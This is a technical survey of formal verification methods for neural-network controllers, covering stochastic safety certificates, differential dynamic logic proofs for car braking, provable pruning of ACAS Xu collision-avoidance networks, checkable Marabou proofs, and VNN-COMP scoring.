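*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a separate verifier for systems described by stochastic differential equations, in which random noise acts at every instant. The method divides the state space into cells, bounds the violation of each condition on each cell and sums these bounds to form the loss. As in set-based training, a loss of zero proves that every condition holds. If V is at least β at every unsafe state, the system reaches its target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β.

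When the system is noisy, V's expected rate of change includes a term for the noise. For one variable with velocity f and noise strength g, the rate is fV′ + ½g²V″, where V′ and V″ are the first and second derivatives of V. If f = −x, g = 0.2x and V = x², the velocity term is −2x² and the noise term is 0.04x², so V still falls on average. The slope of a ReLU network jumps, so the network lacks the second derivative used in this formula. Kong and colleagues use smooth sigmoid functions instead.

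They also prove that if a network satisfies every condition with some margin, its loss reaches zero once the cells are small enough. Training may still fail to find such a network. If it hasn't found one by the time it reaches its compute limit, their algorithm returns "UNSAT", which in logic means that no solution exists but here means only that training did not find one.

The method limits the number of cells by splitting only those with the worst violations and merging neighbouring cells that easily satisfy the conditions. The number of cells still grows quickly. The table shows the work needed to prove a 95% probability for versions of one system with different numbers of state variables.

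| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

These times may understate the growth, because the networks for four and five variables had a smaller second hidden layer. An earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues, which verifies the certificate after training, ran out of memory with three variables. But it was faster on a two-variable pendulum, taking 129 seconds while the newer method took 423.

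The method can also train a controller along with V. For a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables, it took 23 hours to produce a controller proved to take the aircraft from near-hover to forward flight with a probability of at least 95%. Every simulated flight succeeded, so the true probability may be well above this bound.

For a system with ten variables, Kong and colleagues check randomly sampled states instead of cells and train only the last layer of V. This took 94 seconds with a million samples. The result guarantees, with very high confidence, that the conditions fail on at most 0.013% of states, weighted by the sampling distribution. They report a success probability of 0.999994, but this is guaranteed only if the conditions hold on every state. Even a small set of states where they fail could matter if the system often passes through it.

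### Certificates from value functions

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already estimate a value function, which gives a policy's expected total reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitable reward makes this function a certificate.

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a target region, which it never leaves once inside, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The value is 10 inside the target and 10 × 0.9ᵏ at k steps away. Subtracting the value from 10 gives a quantity that falls as the system approaches the target, from 2.71 at three steps away to 1.9 at two, 1 at one and 0 inside. If movement is random, this quantity still falls on average, provided that the policy is certain to reach the target and the expected time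 to do so is bounded.

Other rewards cover more complex specifications, such as repeatedly visiting two places without ever entering a hole. But the theorems apply only to policies that satisfy the specification with probability 1, so they do not cover a policy that is safe with probability 99%.

After training, a program must still check the certificate's conditions to complete the proof, because the theorems assume that the policy already satisfies the specification. If the conditions hold, the certificate is valid however it was found.

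Abate and colleagues tested this on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, where a move goes in the intended direction two-thirds of the time. For each of eight specifications, they computed exact value functions for one policy that satisfied it with probability 1 and one that did not. The check accepted every certificate for the satisfying policies and rejected all the others. PRISM, a program for computing probabilities in finite models, confirmed the results.

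PRISM can already analyse grids of this size, so the method would be more useful for systems with continuous states. In those systems, a neural network would have to approximate the value function, and its errors could make the certificate increase where it should decrease. Abate and colleagues have not yet tested this case.

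## Car controllers tied to a proved braking rule

The certificates in the previous section came from a search that could fail. For a car approaching an obstacle, an engineer can derive a safe rule from the equations of motion and have a computer check the proof. The remaining task is to prove that a neural network always obeys the rule.

### When a car may accelerate

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², and its controller makes a new decision at least every 0.5 seconds. The car must still be able to stop before the obstacle when the next decision comes, whatever the controller chooses now. A car braking at rate B from speed v needs v²/(2B) metres to stop.

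| Choice | Distance covered in 0.5 s | Speed afterwards | Distance to stop from there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 9.375 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.625 m | 40 m |
| Coast | 10 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m |
| Accelerate | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | 54.35 m |

The car may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 54.35 metres away. For any speed v, acceleration A and cycle length T, the distance d must satisfy

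d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

This rule works for a journey of any length because it keeps the slack, d − v²/(2B), positive. The slack is the distance that would remain between the car and the obstacle if the car braked to a stop now. Braking leaves the slack unchanged, because the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. Accelerating for a full cycle uses up 14.35 metres of slack in this example, and the rule permits it only if the car has more than that. The car therefore never reaches the obstacle.

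### A logic for programs and motion

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, can express this argument as a formal proof. Its programs contain ordinary instructions as well as differential equations, which describe how quantities change continuously. The braking example becomes

d > v²/(2B) → [((a := −B ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0})*] d > 0.

The symbol ∪ means a choice between braking and accelerating, and "?safe" permits acceleration only if the rule above holds. The part in curly brackets lets the car move for at most T seconds without reversing. The star repeats the whole program any number of times, and the square brackets require d > 0 after every possible run. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses the same general form for a train that must stop before a given point.

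A dL program that leaves the controller's choice open, as this one does, is called a control envelope. A proof about the envelope covers every controller that stays within it. Engineers can write the conditions under which each action is safe themselves, or compute them with a tool such as *CESAR* (2023).

KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for dL in which a user guides the proof and a core program checks it. *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* (Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021) reports that the core has about 2,000 lines of code and has been formally verified. KeYmaera X can reason about differential equations without solving them, for instance by showing that the slack stays constant while the car brakes.

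### From the rule to the network

Loading a neural network into KeYmaera X would make the proof unmanageable. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced a method called VerSAILLE that keeps the network out of it:

1. Prove in KeYmaera X that the control envelope is safe. The proof supplies an invariant, such as d > v²/(2B), that holds throughout every run.
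2. Use a tool called ModelPlex to turn the envelope into a formula that states which outputs are allowed for each input.
3. Have a network verifier search for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's output breaks the formula.

If a sound verifier establishes that no such state exists, the car stays safe indefinitely under the network's control. The proof treats the network as if it were rewritten as a dL program. From any state that satisfies the invariant, this program makes a decision that the envelope allows, so the next state also satisfies the invariant. The same reasoning applies to every later decision.

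In the braking example, suppose the network can output any acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s². At 20 m/s and 45 metres from the obstacle, coasting would break the rule, but braking at 2.5 m/s² would leave just enough room to stop. The verifier has to check the network's output at every distance and speed that satisfy the invariant. It doesn't need to check states in which a crash is already unavoidable, because a car that starts safely never reaches them.

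### Conditions that contain squares

Stopping distance depends on the square of speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second procedure, Mosaic, which encloses each curved condition between straight lines.

For speeds between 20 and 22 m/s, for example, the stopping distance v²/10 lies between 4.2v − 44.1 and 4.2v − 44. If the network's choice satisfies the stricter linear condition, it is safe. If the choice falls in the 10-centimetre band between the two lines, the linear conditions cannot determine whether it is safe.

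Mosaic checks exactly whether each apparent counterexample is real. It finds the surrounding region where no ReLU switches on or off, substitutes the network's linear formula for that region into the original condition and passes the result to a solver for polynomial formulas. The solver handles only as many variables as the network has inputs, regardless of the number of neurons. This exact check makes Mosaic complete as well as sound for ReLU networks, though its worst-case running time still grows exponentially.

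The conditions can also combine many alternatives with "and" and "or". Mosaic divides the inputs into separate regions and then collects all the forbidden outputs for each, so the verifier doesn't analyse the same inputs repeatedly. For one aircraft problem, this produced about 19,000 queries, whereas expanding the formula directly could have produced 39 trillion cases.

### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

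Teuber and colleagues tested the method on a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Their larger network, with four layers of 64 ReLUs, chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and simulations confirmed that some of these actions led to crashes. They retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where the verifier had found counterexamples. The retrained network was provably safe except when the cars were almost touching, where an emergency brake could take over.

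Verifying the retrained network took 124 seconds. Other tools follow the network and the car's motion together for a limited time, and their errors build up. Of four such tools, only one proved anything about the larger network, and it took 711 seconds to prove that 0.009% of the states stay safe for 0.1 seconds.

The aircraft networks give a pilot advisories to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. Teuber and colleagues considered cases where the other aircraft flies level, and left out the advisory "clear of conflict". The networks were safe after two of the eight possible previous advisories and unsafe after the other six. In one counterexample, a network issued an advisory to climb and then one to descend, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. One of the two safety proofs succeeded only because Mosaic could rule out false counterexamples exactly.

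An airship controlled by the trained network flew through gusts for 30,000 test steps without crashing. The verifier still found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the input space. Crashes required particular sequences of gusts, which random testing rarely produced.

### A highway with a driver who may brake

The constant-speed assumption is a serious limitation because a car in front may brake at any moment. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) removes the assumption for two cars in a single lane. Its rule compares where the two cars would stop if the front car braked as hard as possible and the rear car braked at only its guaranteed minimum.

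Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the front car can brake at 8 m/s², which would stop it in 25 metres. A rear car with the braking and acceleration from the earlier example needs 54.35 metres to stop if it first accelerates for half a second, so the gap must be more than 29.35 metres. Prebet and colleagues proved the rule in KeYmaera X for all permitted values of speed, braking, acceleration and reaction time. They also proved a matching rule for a car approached from behind.

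The study used highway-env, a driving simulator, and its organisers supplied trained networks and a written specification. These networks were unsuitable because their "brake" action lowered a target speed, which did not always slow the car. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and speed up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a network whose three actions directly braked, coasted or accelerated.

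The verifier took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions with counterexamples. Simulations that started in these regions produced 538 crashes with the simulator's usual drivers, and braking could have prevented all of them. When the front car made an emergency stop, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes. The simulated drivers rarely made such stops, so the network had probably not learned to expect them. The simulator also always gave the network's car full braking power, although the specification allowed for less.

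In a separate test with a front car that braked hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, even though a crash was avoidable from every starting state. Prebet and colleagues then used the proved rule to check each action as the car drove. Replacing unsafe actions with braking prevented every crash, and so did replacing them with the safe action the network ranked highest.

They also trained a smaller network with more frequent emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions with counterexamples, and simulations from them produced thousands of crashes. So neither network was proved safe. These crash counts do not measure how often the networks would crash in normal driving, because the simulations started where the verifier had found problems.

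In 221 of these simulations, the car crashed even if it braked fully, which the KeYmaera X proof rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator advances time in small steps, which makes its arithmetic inexact. If a simulator takes ten steps per second and holds the speed constant during each, a car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 41 metres to stop instead of 40, which can turn a safe stop into a crash. With shorter steps, these false crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

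### The embedding gap

A proof about a car uses metres and seconds, but engineers usually rescale a network's inputs to a standard range before training. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting proofs about the physical quantities with proofs about the rescaled ones.

The example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. At each step, the car's sideways position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed, and a network then adjusts the velocity. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres.

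Let s be the latest sensor reading and r the one before it. If both are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's adjustment must be within 1.25 of r − 2s. An adjustment of exactly r − 2s would cancel the car's current position and velocity from the equation for its next position. The car's next distance from the centre is therefore at most the sum of the change in wind speed (at most 1), the sensor errors (at most 0.75 in total) and the network's deviation from r − 2s (less than 1.25). This sum is less than 3 metres, so the car stays on the road. The next reading is then also within 3.25 metres, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

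The network, however, receives positions rescaled from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1. In these units, a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and the condition becomes 2.75 < 16s − 8r + y < 5.25, where y is the network's output. An engineer who gets one of these numbers wrong could have a valid proof about the network and a valid proof about the car that cannot be combined. To train the network, the engineer must also express the condition as a loss function.

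Vehicle is a language in which the engineer writes the condition once, in metres, together with the rescaling. Its compiler produces the loss function, the queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a statement that the engineer can use in a proof assistant to prove that the car stays on the road. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

Daggitt and colleagues proved that the translations for training and verification agree with the original condition, but they did not prove this for the proof assistant's translation. The proof assistant also accepts Marabou's result without checking a proof of it. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network, so the larger proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

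This version of Vehicle cannot handle the braking rule because Marabou accepts only linear conditions. VerSAILLE can, but Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) object in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that VerSAILLE's users have to join the network proof and the KeYmaera X proof by hand. Their extension of Vehicle exports conditions to four proof assistants. They used one of these, Rocq, to prove that a medical device with a neural controller and continuous dynamics stays safe for unlimited time.

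### Sensors, brakes and other drivers

The braking rule is only as reliable as the numbers in it. Suppose a wet road reduces braking from 5 to 4 m/s². A car that accelerates 54.35 metres from an obstacle, the closest the rule allows, would hit it at about 9.4 m/s. A designer can assume 4 m/s² from the start, but the car may then accelerate only when it is more than 65.4 metres away.

The car also needs a margin for sensor errors. If the sensor may overstate the distance by 1 metre, the car needs 1 metre more. If it may report a speed of 21 m/s as 20 m/s, the car needs another 4.8 metres. The crosswind proof includes a limit on sensor error, but the highway proof assumes that the network receives the correct positions and speeds.

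Prebet and colleagues allow the other driver to brake or accelerate at any time within fixed limits, but assume that the driver stays in the same lane. A car that cuts in from another lane could leave too little room to stop, and the proof does not cover journeys that start that way. To verify the second network with up to five cars, they also had to assume that each car farther ahead was faster than the one behind it.

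Real vehicles differ from the model in other ways. Kopylov and colleagues proved a steering rule for an off-road vehicle, modelled as a single point that turns instantly on flat ground. A safety check derived from the proof worked well in a simple simulation, but they concluded that the model needed more work to match the real vehicle.

Some of these assumptions can be checked while the car drives. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes monitors that compare the vehicle's surroundings with the model and switch to a fallback controller when the two don't match. On the highway, the simulator differed from the model so often that a full check would have disabled the shield in most states, so Prebet and colleagues checked only whether the car was still in a state from which it could stop safely. Even a full check may come too late, because if weak brakes first show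 during an emergency stop, the car has already used up the distance it needed.

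## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: provable pruning and checkable proofs

An engineer who uses Vehicle to prove that a car stays on the road has to trust Marabou's result about the network without checking it. Marabou can also produce a proof of its result that a separate program can check. Much of the research on these proofs uses networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have also used Marabou to find neurons that a developer can delete from these networks without changing their outputs.

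The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing ACAS Xu when Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues wrote *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2019). One proposed version uses 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft are at similar heights. Each network receives five numbers, which give the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

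One safety property is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. To check it, a verifier searches the inputs that fit this description for a counterexample, which is an input where "clear of conflict" scores lower than or equal to each of the four turns.

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the standard benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and another six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions. Early verifiers took seconds to days per question and left some unanswered. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per question.

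### Neurons that are always off

Drones have limited memory, so the developers of these networks wanted them to be as small as possible. Developers usually shrink a network by deleting connections with small weights and then retraining it. Gokulanathan and colleagues instead look for ReLU neurons that output zero for every input. Deleting these neurons doesn't change the network's outputs, because they contribute nothing to later layers.

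A neuron can be useless even if none of its weights is small. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, and a third subtracts one from the other using weights of 1 and −1. The third neuron is always zero, but a method that removes only neurons with small weights would keep it.

Gokulanathan and colleagues find these neurons in three steps:

1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and rule out every neuron that is ever positive.
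2. For each remaining neuron, use Marabou to search for an input that makes it positive. The query leaves out all later layers, since they cannot affect the neuron.
3. Delete the neurons for which Marabou proves that no such input exists.

The 45 networks have 13,500 hidden neurons, of which 1,069 were still candidates for removal after the random runs. Marabou proved that 535 of these were always off, found inputs that activated 15, and reached its four-hour limit on the other 519. The method removed 4% of a network's neurons on average, and at most 29 out of 300.

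The unanswered queries alone used more than 2,000 hours of computing time, although they can run in parallel. Many of the 519 neurons are probably always off too, because nearly all the candidates that Marabou settled turned out to be always off, but the method cannot remove them without a proof.

The queries also do not quite prove Gokulanathan and colleagues' claim that the smaller networks are completely equivalent to the originals. Marabou could not search directly for nonzero values, so the researchers searched for values of at least 0.01. A neuron whose value never exceeds 0.005 would be treated as always zero, but deleting it could slightly change the outputs. Different thresholds gave almost the same set of neurons, so such cases are probably rare.

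### Other redundant neurons

In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) extend the method to neurons that are sometimes or always on. They replace a ReLU with a linear formula and merge that formula into the next layer. They consider four kinds of redundancy.

| Redundancy | When it applies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | The ReLU is always off or always on | All outputs |
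| Forward | Later layers cancel the effect of the change | All outputs |
| Result-preserving | The change never alters which class wins | The network's choice, but not its scores |
| Relaxed | A straight line is close enough to the ReLU | All outputs, to within a bound |

Suppose a neuron computes y = ReLU(a + b + 3), where a and b lie between −1 and 1. Its input is always at least 1, so y always equals a + b + 3. If the next neuron computes 2y + 1, it can compute 2a + 2b + 7 instead, and y is no longer needed.

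As an example of forward redundancy, suppose y varies between 0 and 1, and the only neuron that uses it computes ReLU(y − 5). That neuron always outputs zero, so replacing y with 0 does not change the network's outputs. To prove this kind of redundancy, the verifier searches for an input on which the original and changed networks produce different outputs. For result-preserving redundancy, it searches for an input on which they make different choices.

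Relaxed redundancy applies to neurons that switch on and off. If a ReLU's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the best straight line differs from the ReLU by at most −lu/(2(u − l)). For inputs between −1 and 1, the line is x/2 + ¼ and the largest error is ¼. For inputs between −0.01 and 1, the largest error is only about 0.005, because the ReLU is on for almost the entire range.

Across the full range of inputs, these additions removed few extra neurons. Removing the neurons that were always off cut 4% of all neurons, and also removing those that were always on raised the total to 4.2%. Allowing an error of up to 0.001 per neuron raised it to 4.6%, with a guaranteed output error of at most 2.64. Allowing 0.01 per neuron raised it to 4.9%, but the bound on the output error grew to 525. That is a weak guarantee, although Lahav and Katz consider these bounds far from tight.

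Removing a neuron that is always on does not necessarily save arithmetic. When each layer has 50 neurons, removing one eliminates 100 connections, but merging its formula into the next layer can require up to 2,500 new connections between the layers on either side. All the neurons removed from the same layer can share these new connections, so removal saves arithmetic only if the layer loses many neurons.

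### A separate network for each part of the input range

A neuron that switches on and off over the full range of inputs may stay on, or stay off, within a small part of it. Lahav and Katz therefore divide the range of each of the five inputs into eight equal parts, which gives 32,768 boxes, and simplify a separate copy of the network for each box. To evaluate an input, the system finds its box and runs that box's copy.

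They first use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to bound each neuron's value, with a limit of ten seconds per bound. Random runs then rule out many of the remaining candidates, and Marabou checks the rest.

In 50 randomly chosen boxes, the procedure removed an average of 82.5% of the neurons, although the paper's introduction gives the reduction as up to 71%. Gurobi's bounds accounted for the removal of 68.5% of all neurons, Marabou's check for always-on or always-off neurons accounted for another 1.7%, and the remaining 12.3% were result-preserving. The procedure removed every neuron in some boxes, leaving a single linear formula, but only 58% in another.

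Removing two neurons together can change the advisory even if removing either one alone would not. Lahav and Katz therefore ran a final query on each full set of result-preserving neurons, and the query succeeded in 75% of the boxes.

The smaller copies need less computation per decision but far more storage in total. If each copy keeps about 52 neurons, the full set has about 1.7 million, compared with 300 in the original network. Lahav and Katz recommend slicing where storage is plentiful and speed matters. It does not suit a drone with little memory, although limited memory was the original reason for shrinking these networks.

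### What pruning preserves

Ordinary pruning can remove many more neurons than these proofs allow, and a smaller network is often easier to verify. But Lahav and Katz point out that the pruned network may behave very differently from the original on some inputs. Retraining changes its behaviour further. Any safety property proved for the original network therefore needs a new proof for the pruned one.

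Some existing proofs still apply after provable pruning. If pruning leaves all the outputs unchanged, every proof about those outputs still holds. If it preserves only the choice of advisory, a proof that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when it shouldn't still holds, but a proved limit on the size of a score may not. If each score may change by up to 0.02, the proof about "clear of conflict" still holds wherever that advisory previously scored more than 0.04 above the best turn.

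Two networks with identical outputs can still differ in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called Relusplitter that deliberately makes networks harder to verify. It takes networks, including some from ACAS Xu, and builds equivalent ones in which ReLUs that were always on or always off now switch between the two. Competition organisers use these networks to test verifiers.

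Every provable removal depends on a program's answer being correct. If Marabou wrongly reports that a neuron is always off, the smaller network may give different advice from the original. Both pruning studies predate Marabou's ability to produce proofs, and most of the removals in the slicing experiment relied on Gurobi. A developer would have had to trust these programs or repeat the work with different ones.

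### A contradiction for every case

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe the 2022 method that Marabou uses to produce proofs. To prove that no input violates the specification, Marabou divides the problem into cases and records a contradiction for each one.

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the specification forbids y from being 2 or more. A violation would have to satisfy 2 ≤ y. There are two cases:

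- **The ReLU is off.** Then y ≤ 0. Combining this with 2 ≤ y gives 2 ≤ 0.
- **The ReLU is on.** Then y = x, so y ≤ x. Adding 2 ≤ y, y ≤ x and x ≤ 1 and cancelling x and y gives 2 ≤ 1.

Both results are false, so no violation exists.

In larger networks, the inequalities usually need different weights before they cancel. Suppose the output is z = 3y, and the specification forbids z ≥ 7. If the ReLU is on, the proof multiplies y ≤ x and x ≤ 1 by 3 and adds them to 7 ≤ z and z ≤ 3y, which leaves the contradiction 7 ≤ 3.

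Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction. Marabou finds the weights by linear programming, and another program can check them using only multiplication, addition and comparison.

Marabou stores the cases as a tree whose root is the whole problem. Each branching divides a case by whether one ReLU is on or off. When a case's linear constraints contradict one another, Marabou stops dividing it and stores the weights at that leaf. The checker confirms the contradiction at every leaf and checks that the tree covers every case. If the proof above left out the case where the ReLU is on, the remaining contradiction would be valid but would not cover positive x.

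Marabou can avoid some branching by deriving tighter bounds. In the example, x ≤ 1 implies ReLU(x) ≤ 1, which contradicts 2 ≤ y, so no branching is needed. This implication depends on the shape of the ReLU, so a weighted sum of linear constraints is not enough to justify it. Marabou records the implication as a separate lemma, with its own weights and the rule used to derive it.

### A checker with its own proof

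A recipient can check such a proof without trusting Marabou, as with proof-carrying code. But as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the result is only as reliable as the checker. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and uses arithmetic that can introduce rounding errors.

A tiny rounding error can make a false proof look valid. Suppose the weighted sum at a leaf gives 0 ≤ 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2. The right-hand side is exactly 0, so there is no contradiction and a violation may exist. But computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers in binary with limited precision and cannot represent these decimals exactly. In the standard 64-bit format, the right-hand side comes out at about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷. A checker using this result would evaluate the inequality as false and wrongly accept the leaf as a contradiction.

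Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rebuilt the checker in Imandra, a programming language with tools for proving programs correct. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes the first version. The checker reads Marabou's proof from a file, rebuilds the tree and checks every node. Imandra's arithmetic is exact, so the leaf in the example would give 0 ≤ 0 and the checker would reject it. Programs run slowly in Imandra's reasoning environment, so the researchers convert the checker to the programming language OCaml and keep the exact arithmetic.

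A checker that uses exact arithmetic can still have errors in its logic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), the same researchers prove the core of the checker correct. They had to state Farkas' lemma in a more general form and prove in Imandra that the checker applies it properly. So if the core accepts the weights at a leaf, the constraints there have no solution. They call the checker Imarabou and believe it is the first proof checker for neural-network verification whose core has been proved correct.

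In 2025, Isac and colleagues still listed support for Marabou's bound-tightening lemmas as future work for this checker. Those lemmas help Marabou avoid branching, so leaving them out could make proofs much harder to find. A user also has to trust Imandra and the software that runs the checker, and make sure the constraints in the proof file describe the right network and property.

### Making proofs smaller

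Marabou's proofs can be very large because it stores each lemma immediately, before it is clear whether the lemma will be useful. On the ACAS Xu problems that all the tested methods solved, its proofs averaged about 302,000 sets of weights, counting both leaves and lemmas. Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu problems.

Isac and colleagues shorten proofs by working backwards from the contradictions and keeping only the lemmas that a leaf uses, directly or through another lemma. They then look for lemmas that a contradiction uses but does not need. Suppose a weighted sum gives 0 ≤ −2 using a lemma that lowers one neuron's upper limit from 1 to 0. If the old limit would still give 0 ≤ −1, the proof does not need the lemma. The method tries the lemmas with the smallest effect first, to drop as many as possible before the contradiction disappears.

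Marabou applies this method each time it completes a leaf, so it can delete unused lemmas during the search. The table shows average results before and after this change.

| Networks | Sets of weights | Checking time (s) | Verification time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 | 266 → 295 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 | 87 → 93 |
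| Digit classifiers | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 | 1,278 → 1,583 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.58 |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 14.9 |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 | 60.9 → 59.7 |

Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. For the digit classifiers, the original proofs took an average of 27 minutes to check and 21 to find. Shortening them cut the combined time from 49 minutes to 31, even though verification became slower.

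Smaller proofs also allowed Marabou to solve more problems. With a five-hour limit, it originally solved 123 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems. When it only removed unused lemmas, it solved 151 and ran out of time on the other 29, but never ran out of memory. The full method also searched for unnecessary lemmas, which made the proofs shorter, but it solved 148 problems.

These checking times are for Marabou's own checker, so they do not show how long a checker with exact arithmetic would take. One ACAS Xu problem either failed the proof check or ran out of memory, depending on the method. Isac and colleagues suspect that rounding errors in Marabou were the cause. A similar failure occurred on these networks in an earlier evaluation of Marabou's proofs.

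### Proving a property on a simpler network

Another way to get a shorter proof is to simplify the network first. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose proving the property on a smaller "abstract" network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. A second proof shows that the abstract network's outputs do include them, and together the two proofs establish the property for the original network.

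Suppose a hidden neuron always has a value between 0.09 and 0.11 and feeds the output with a weight of −5, so it contributes between −0.55 and −0.45. The abstract network replaces this contribution with an unknown number from the same range. If the property holds for every number in the range, it also holds for the original network.

This differs from pruning because the smaller, abstract network is used only in the proof. The aircraft still runs the original, so the abstract network can be imprecise as long as it is accurate enough to prove the property. If Marabou finds a violation in the abstract network, the method tests the same input on the original. If the original passes, the simplification caused the violation, so the method restores some detail and tries again.

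The checker only has to recompute the ranges and confirm that the abstract network accounts for them, regardless of how the software selected the neurons to leave out. The same kind of proof could justify removing a neuron that is always off. Such a neuron contributes exactly 0, so the abstract network would give the same outputs as the original.

Elboher and colleagues present this as work in progress. They explain how to combine Marabou with CORA, a verifier that can merge neurons, but report no measurements. Their method should produce shorter proofs when the abstract network is much smaller than the original, but it may save little if it has to restore most of the neurons.

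### Rounding in the deployed network

An exact checker removes the risk that rounding errors produce a false proof. But Marabou's proof still applies to a network computed with exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds almost every result.

The results can depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives a slightly larger result than adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1. Two computers can therefore run the same network and get slightly different scores. If the exact score for "clear of conflict" is barely above the score for a left turn, rounding may reverse their order, and the aircraft would then receive advice that the proof rules out.

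A designer could allow for this by proving a stronger property. If rounding changes each score by at most 0.001, it is enough to prove that "clear of conflict" always scores more than 0.002 above the best turn. This requires a reliable bound on the rounding error for the specific hardware and software. Isac and colleagues say that modelling particular implementations of a network remains a challenge for the whole field.

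VNN-COMP's organisers face the same problem when they check counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that met the specification to within a small tolerance, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "violation" that existed only because of the tolerance.

In 2026, the input had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers ran each input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and could be used to penalise verifiers that had reported no violation. If the output was within 0.0001 of a violation, the verifier still received full points, but the result did not count against the others, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both receive full points.

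Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that even the exact test depends on how ONNX Runtime rounds. The test gives a reproducible result for the competition, but another program could classify a borderline case differently.

### Do the fastest verifiers produce proofs?

VNN-COMP does not require a proof when a verifier reports that a property holds. A verifier earns 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or is violated, loses 150 for an incorrect answer and scores zero if it gives no answer. The organisers usually do not know the correct answer in advance. If verifiers' answers conflict, those reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample; otherwise, "holds" is treated as correct. A verifier that wrongly reports "holds" therefore still earns 10 points if no verifier finds a counterexample.

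The large penalty discourages guessing, but even if the organisers caught every error, guessing "holds" would still raise an entrant's expected score if the guess was right more than 93.75% of the time. One entrant, SobolBox, reports "holds" when it finds no violation among the inputs it samples. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are not sound. The organisers nevertheless counted 204 "holds" results for SobolBox, and only two incorrect results of any kind.

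The competition includes problems designed to expose unsound verifiers. One benchmark contains counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Another encodes 100 logic puzzles, half with a solution and half without, as neural networks, so the correct answers are known. These tests can reveal bugs, but passing them does not prove that a verifier's results on ACAS Xu are correct.

The 2026 report does not indicate that the fastest verifiers produce checkable proofs. Its descriptions of the top three, alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, do not mention proofs. Neither does its description of fourth-placed NeuralSAT, although NeuralSAT's developers have published a paper on generating and checking them. Marabou did not compete.

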